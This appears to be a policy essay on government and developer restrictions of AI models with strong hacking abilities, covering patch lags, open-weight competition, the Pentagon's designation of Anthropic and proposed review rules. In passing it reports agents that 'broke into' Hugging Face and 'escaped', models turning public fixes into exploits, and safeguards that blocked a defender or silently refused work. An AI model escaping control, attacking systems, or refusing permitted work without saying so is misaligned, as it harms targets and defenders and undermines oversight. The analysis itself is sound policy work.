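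The number of flaws matters as well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, and roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A company with 1,200 flaws would fix 180 of them in six months at the old pace of 30 a month, but all of them in under three months at Mozilla's April pace. Few organisations have Mozilla's staff, though, and by early November open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

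Mythos gives a rough check on these lags. Partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April and GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the head start lasted four to five months if Anthropic's 12% and 14% are the right comparison. That is shorter than Anthropic estimated in June, when it expected the head start to last another 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the leading closed models on Irregular's longer attacks, so defenders probably had more time against intruders who needed a complete, unattended break-in.

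A published fix can lead attackers to the flaw it repairs, so the table is too optimistic in assuming that they have to find flaws themselves. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes and eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows.

Attackers can now do some of this with an open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In the table, the hospital software firm finishes its fixes on 1 June, but the last hospital installs them on 1 September. During those three months, an attacker could use an open-weight model weaker than Model X, and restricting Model X would make no difference.

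### Is a few months' delay worth its cost?

Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this, because a limit on access only has to last until the most important repairs are done, and defenders get a new head start with each new generation of models. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for this reason. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Papadatos, a critic of open release, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack.

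Opponents reply that the limits mostly burden honest users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face sought help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with Z.ai's open-weight GLM instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The blocked requests delayed the victim without stopping the attackers. Defense Access might now help a company in that position, but only if it had applied beforehand, since even Anthropic's two-day target for answering applications is slow during a break-in.

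Security firms complain that they cannot plan around the limits. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their firm, Hacktron, began testing open-weight models because closed ones could fall under export controls or lose abilities without notice. They object more to hidden refusals than to open ones, because a defender who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened the model may conclude that the code is safe. Developers could fix this by telling users when a safeguard has intervened.

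Allies have a similar complaint. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that unpredictable US decisions about access to Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were pushing users towards Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use of American models rose by two-thirds between May and June 2026, while use of Chinese ones tripled. Price probably explains much of the difference, since an average task in one set of tests cost $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable. The usage figures therefore do not show how many customers left because of the restrictions.

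The White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so a closed model can face a review that its open-weight equivalent avoids, even though the open one is harder to control after release. Forbidding Americans to download the weights would not solve this, because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites, as jyn points out.

A delay of four to seven months seems worthwhile for a model that is clearly ahead of any open-weight model, provided defenders get access on the first day and the access rules are public. The case weakens once an open-weight model does equally well on the same hacking tests. The restriction then mainly inconveniences honest users, and a government or developer would need another reason to keep it. It could expire automatically at that point unless someone showed that the closed model was still more dangerous.

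### What evidence would settle it

The lag between closed models and the open-weight models that match them is the easiest thing to measure better. AISI, CAISI or Epoch AI could test every major open-weight model within weeks of its release, on private tasks, with good tools and no safeguards. They could count the lag from the day vetted users first got the matching closed model, instead of from its public sale. They could also give a separate figure for models that run on cheap hardware.

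Repair rates need better measurement, because most published figures count the fixes developers have released rather than the machines that have installed them. Software makers often know what share of their users have updated, and regulators could collect the same figure from hospitals, banks and utilities. If large software makers had nearly finished their repairs after four months and hospitals had hardly started, funding installation would do more good than restricting models for longer.

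Documented misuse would be the strongest evidence but the hardest to collect fairly. Anthropic could see the 2025 attacks because they ran through its servers, but no company sees what a criminal does with a downloaded copy of GLM, so a simple count would make closed models look more dangerous than open ones. Investigators could partly correct for this by recording, for each serious break-in, which model the attackers used if the evidence showed it, how they got it, and whether a fix for the flaw already existed. Many attacks through approved accounts would be a reason to tighten vetting. If most attackers used models that anyone could download, and exploited flaws that already had a fix, stricter limits on closed models would have prevented few of the attacks.

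## Who decides, and how can a decision be challenged?

If a government order cut a hospital off from Model X, both the hospital and the model's developer would want to know who made the decision, on what evidence, and whether anyone could overturn it. The answers vary a great deal between regimes.

| Regime | Who applies the label | Are the criteria public? | Is the company heard? | Can outsiders appeal? | How the label comes off |
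|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of systemic-risk models | European Commission | Yes | Yes, it can rebut the presumption | Rarely, since EU courts mainly hear those whom a decision directly concerns | The Commission accepts the developer's arguments |
| California's frontier law | The developer, using the law's definitions | Yes | Yes, in court if the Attorney General sues | There is no official decision to appeal | Revenue falls to $500 million or less, which ends the heavier duties |
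| Anthropic's access tiers | Anthropic | Mostly, since October 2026 | Rejected applicants can reapply | No | Anthropic changes the tiers or the user's access |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA | No | No published right | No published route | No published procedure |
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Not the test that officials applied | In private talks after the order | Customers can sue, on narrow grounds | Another letter |
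| Enhanced protection for cultural sites | A committee of twelve states | Yes | The state is, but a private owner has no right to apply | Other treaty members can object to a listing | The committee suspends or cancels it |

The two slowest procedures, the EU's and the cultural committee's, give the most people a say. The export letter took effect within hours, and Anthropic got no formal hearing. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a hearing takes time and a jailbreak may need a faster response. But officials can also hold a hearing after an emergency order, and the June letter included no promise of one, before or after.

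### Should the test stay secret?

CBS News reported that the White House had still not published its framework for covered frontier models as of 10 September. There is a serious case for keeping parts of it secret. If developers knew the threshold that triggered the label, they could train a model to score just below it. Publishing the test tasks would also show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA worries about most. A Semafor column adds that early access gives the government a head start on new ways to attack and defend networks, which it would want to keep private anyway.

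These are good reasons to hide the test tasks, and perhaps the passing score, but not the rest of the framework. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many days officials have to decide, how a company can contest a result, or how officials choose trusted partners.

The same column points out that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. It suggests that the government probably has little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If that is right, secrecy mainly stops outsiders from seeing how weak the tests are. Secrecy also gives developers a reason to cooperate that is unrelated to safety. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that a company can learn whether its model is covered only by dealing with the government.

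Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries most about favouritism. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner does not allege that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he objects that under a secret framework, nobody outside the government could tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

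Five Democratic senators raised similar concerns on 4 August, in a letter led by Kirsten Gillibrand. According to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they asked the administration what standards it used to judge a model a national security risk, what legal authority it relied on, and whether its approach might push users towards Chinese models. They supported government action against dangerous models, citing OpenAI's escaped agents, but objected that Commerce and Anthropic had spent 18 days settling the June dispute out of public view, and that Congress could not follow how officials were using a power it had delegated to them.

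Basic questions about the framework were still open in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer might be able to get answers in private, but a hospital, a small security firm or the British government could not count on that.

### CAISI or the NSA

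Some critics want CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to lead instead of the NSA. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that the government does not need coercive powers because CAISI already tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Many other leading developers have now joined Anthropic and OpenAI in making such agreements. OpenAI also supports federal testing, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

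A civilian agency can publish more of its methods and talk more freely to universities and foreign testers than the NSA can. It also has less of a conflict of interest, because the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The NSA may therefore want to keep using a flaw that a civilian agency would want repaired. In the spring, the administration opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the NSA went on using it, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

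The NSA has more relevant expertise than CAISI. Its staff know how real attacks on well-defended networks work, and they can test a model against secret techniques that CAISI may not be allowed to see. CAISI is also small, and it isn't fully independent of the people who impose restrictions, since it belongs to the department that sent Anthropic the June letters. CAISI could still run the process, publish the rules and issue the decisions, while the NSA runs classified tests and reports the results to it. This would give developers a public office where they could contest decisions, while keeping the NSA's techniques secret.

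### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

The best evidence about political misuse comes from a different kind of label, the Pentagon's designation of a supplier as a supply chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier's products from military contracts. The usual concern is that the supplier might spy or commit sabotage.

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to agree by 5 pm on 27 February. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security and forcing it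 to supply Claude. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The government made two designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was illegal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire reasoning was in one four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military was using it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust a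 company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that they had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing before penalising it.

The government won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and allowed by contract. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

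According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority held that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. It excused the lack of a prior hearing because the war with Iran began within days. It also found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm warns that this reasoning could reach well beyond AI, for example to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying.

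Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But it does not justify barring every defence contractor from any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth did in February. The concern is also hard to reconcile with the threat to declare Claude essential and with the Pentagon's continued pursuit of a contract after the ban.

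The evidence of a political motive is therefore substantial, although an appeals court looked at much the same events and rejected that explanation. The case concerns military purchasing, so it does not prove that the June export order was also retaliation, but it shows how a broad label can be applied to a company it was probably not meant for, and how long a challenge takes. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation during the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military purchases in wartime, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation was in force for more than six months before the court ruled on it.

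On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) says this one probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

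### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June to challenge the June export order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Some of its developers were Canadian citizens working in Canada. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and to block it during the case.

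The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government could send a similar letter at any time.

Legion would have faced a difficult case in any event. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging a federal agency, so a plaintiff may have to show that officials broke a clear and mandatory legal limit. A Chinese textile company that Commerce had restricted over alleged human rights abuses made this argument, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit declined to lift the restriction.

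Short orders are especially hard to challenge because courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over. In 2007, while a company's appeal was pending, the State Department ended its policy of refusing that company's applications for arms-export licences. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, and set aside the lower court's judgment. Courts can make an exception for a dispute that is likely to recur and always ends too quickly to litigate. The June order lasted 18 days, so a challenge to a similar order might qualify.

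### Authority from Congress and the First Amendment

According to Just Security, Executive Order 14409 could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence. That would have required an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and the order relies on no such statute. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *West Virginia v. EPA* supports this view because it requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress before making decisions of vast economic and political importance. Deciding which AI models Americans may use would probably qualify. Commerce's export powers provide some authority, but it is disputed whether they cover someone who only sends questions to a server.

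A statute would settle who has the power, but not whether the First Amendment allows it. Opponents can argue that software is a form of expression, so requiring a licence to release it is a prior restraint, meaning a rule that people must get permission before speaking. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption source code, including by posting it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts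 have avoided the question in other cases. Leval (2020), writing for the Second Circuit, dismissed a constitutional challenge to an arms-export licensing rule as moot because the rule did not cover what the plaintiff wanted to do.

Supporters of licensing can reply that programmers read source code to learn ideas, but nobody reads billions of model weights for that purpose. They can add that a licence based on a model's hacking skill would regulate what the model can do, much as a safety rule regulates a machine. This argument is fairly strong for closed models like Model X, whose developer publishes no code or weights. It is weaker for the model's answers, which are text that people want to read, and for a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them.

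The objection is much stronger if approval depends on the viewpoints in a model's outputs. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could hold models "hostage for political concessions", and Conner thinks the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. A law could reduce that risk by limiting the review to a short list of dangerous abilities and forbidding officials to consider viewpoints.

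Procedure also affects whether a restriction is constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed review before release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill, under which Commerce would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model, comes closer to meeting these conditions than a secret benchmark does. If courts treated models like films, some of the slow procedure that critics dislike in the bill might be unavoidable.

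### Foreign governments and users

The June order mainly affected people abroad, who had no formal part in the decision. The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to Fable and Mythos while evaluating them, so an order meant to improve security interrupted a close ally's safety testing.

Foreign users also have few legal rights. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreigners inside the United States are better protected, but most users abroad would need an American company like Legion to bring a case that happened to help them.

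The American government can fairly answer that export controls exist to protect the United States, and that no country lets foreigners vote on its security decisions. It still has a reason to listen to them, since unpredictable decisions may push them towards Chinese models. Allied governments could get advance notice, a named official to contact, and continued access for their testing institutes, without getting a veto. States on the cultural committee do vote on each other's sites, but that committee seldom has to act within hours.

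### Rules that would answer each side

Supporters of strong government powers mostly want the government to be able to act quickly and in secret, while their critics want it to give reasons for its decisions and allow them to be reviewed. A law could give each side much of what it wants.

| Concern | Possible rule | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model cannot wait for a hearing | Officials act at once, but the order lapses after 30 days unless a judge extends it | Officials may have to go to court before they understand the danger |
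| Published tests help attackers | Test tasks stay classified, but each developer sees its own score, and the agency publishes its procedure and error rates | Developers can still learn roughly where the threshold lies |
| The evidence is secret | A judge sees all of it, and a lawyer with a security clearance argues for the company | The company cannot fully instruct its own lawyer |
| Officials might favour friends | The agency publishes how it chooses trusted partners and who they are | The names show attackers whose accounts to steal |
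| Officials can withdraw an order before a court rules | They must give written reasons within a week and send them to Congress, even if the order has ended | Hurried reasons may be poor ones |
| Foreign staff and allies lose access without cause | They keep it unless officials give a specific reason | A spy could be among them |

Several of these rules build on proposals by Conner, who would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The automatic 30-day limit probably matters most, because it makes the government justify a longer restriction instead of making the company or a customer sue to end it.

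If Commerce restricted Model X on 1 May after a report of a serious jailbreak, these rules would let the company's foreign engineers start fixing the flaw that evening. Commerce would have to give its reasons in writing by 8 May, and the company could reply with its own tests. If the flaw were still dangerous at the end of the month, officials could show a judge the evidence and ask for more time. Otherwise, the hospital would regain access to Model X on 31 May. Under a letter like the one in June 2026, nobody could tell the hospital when or whether it would regain access.
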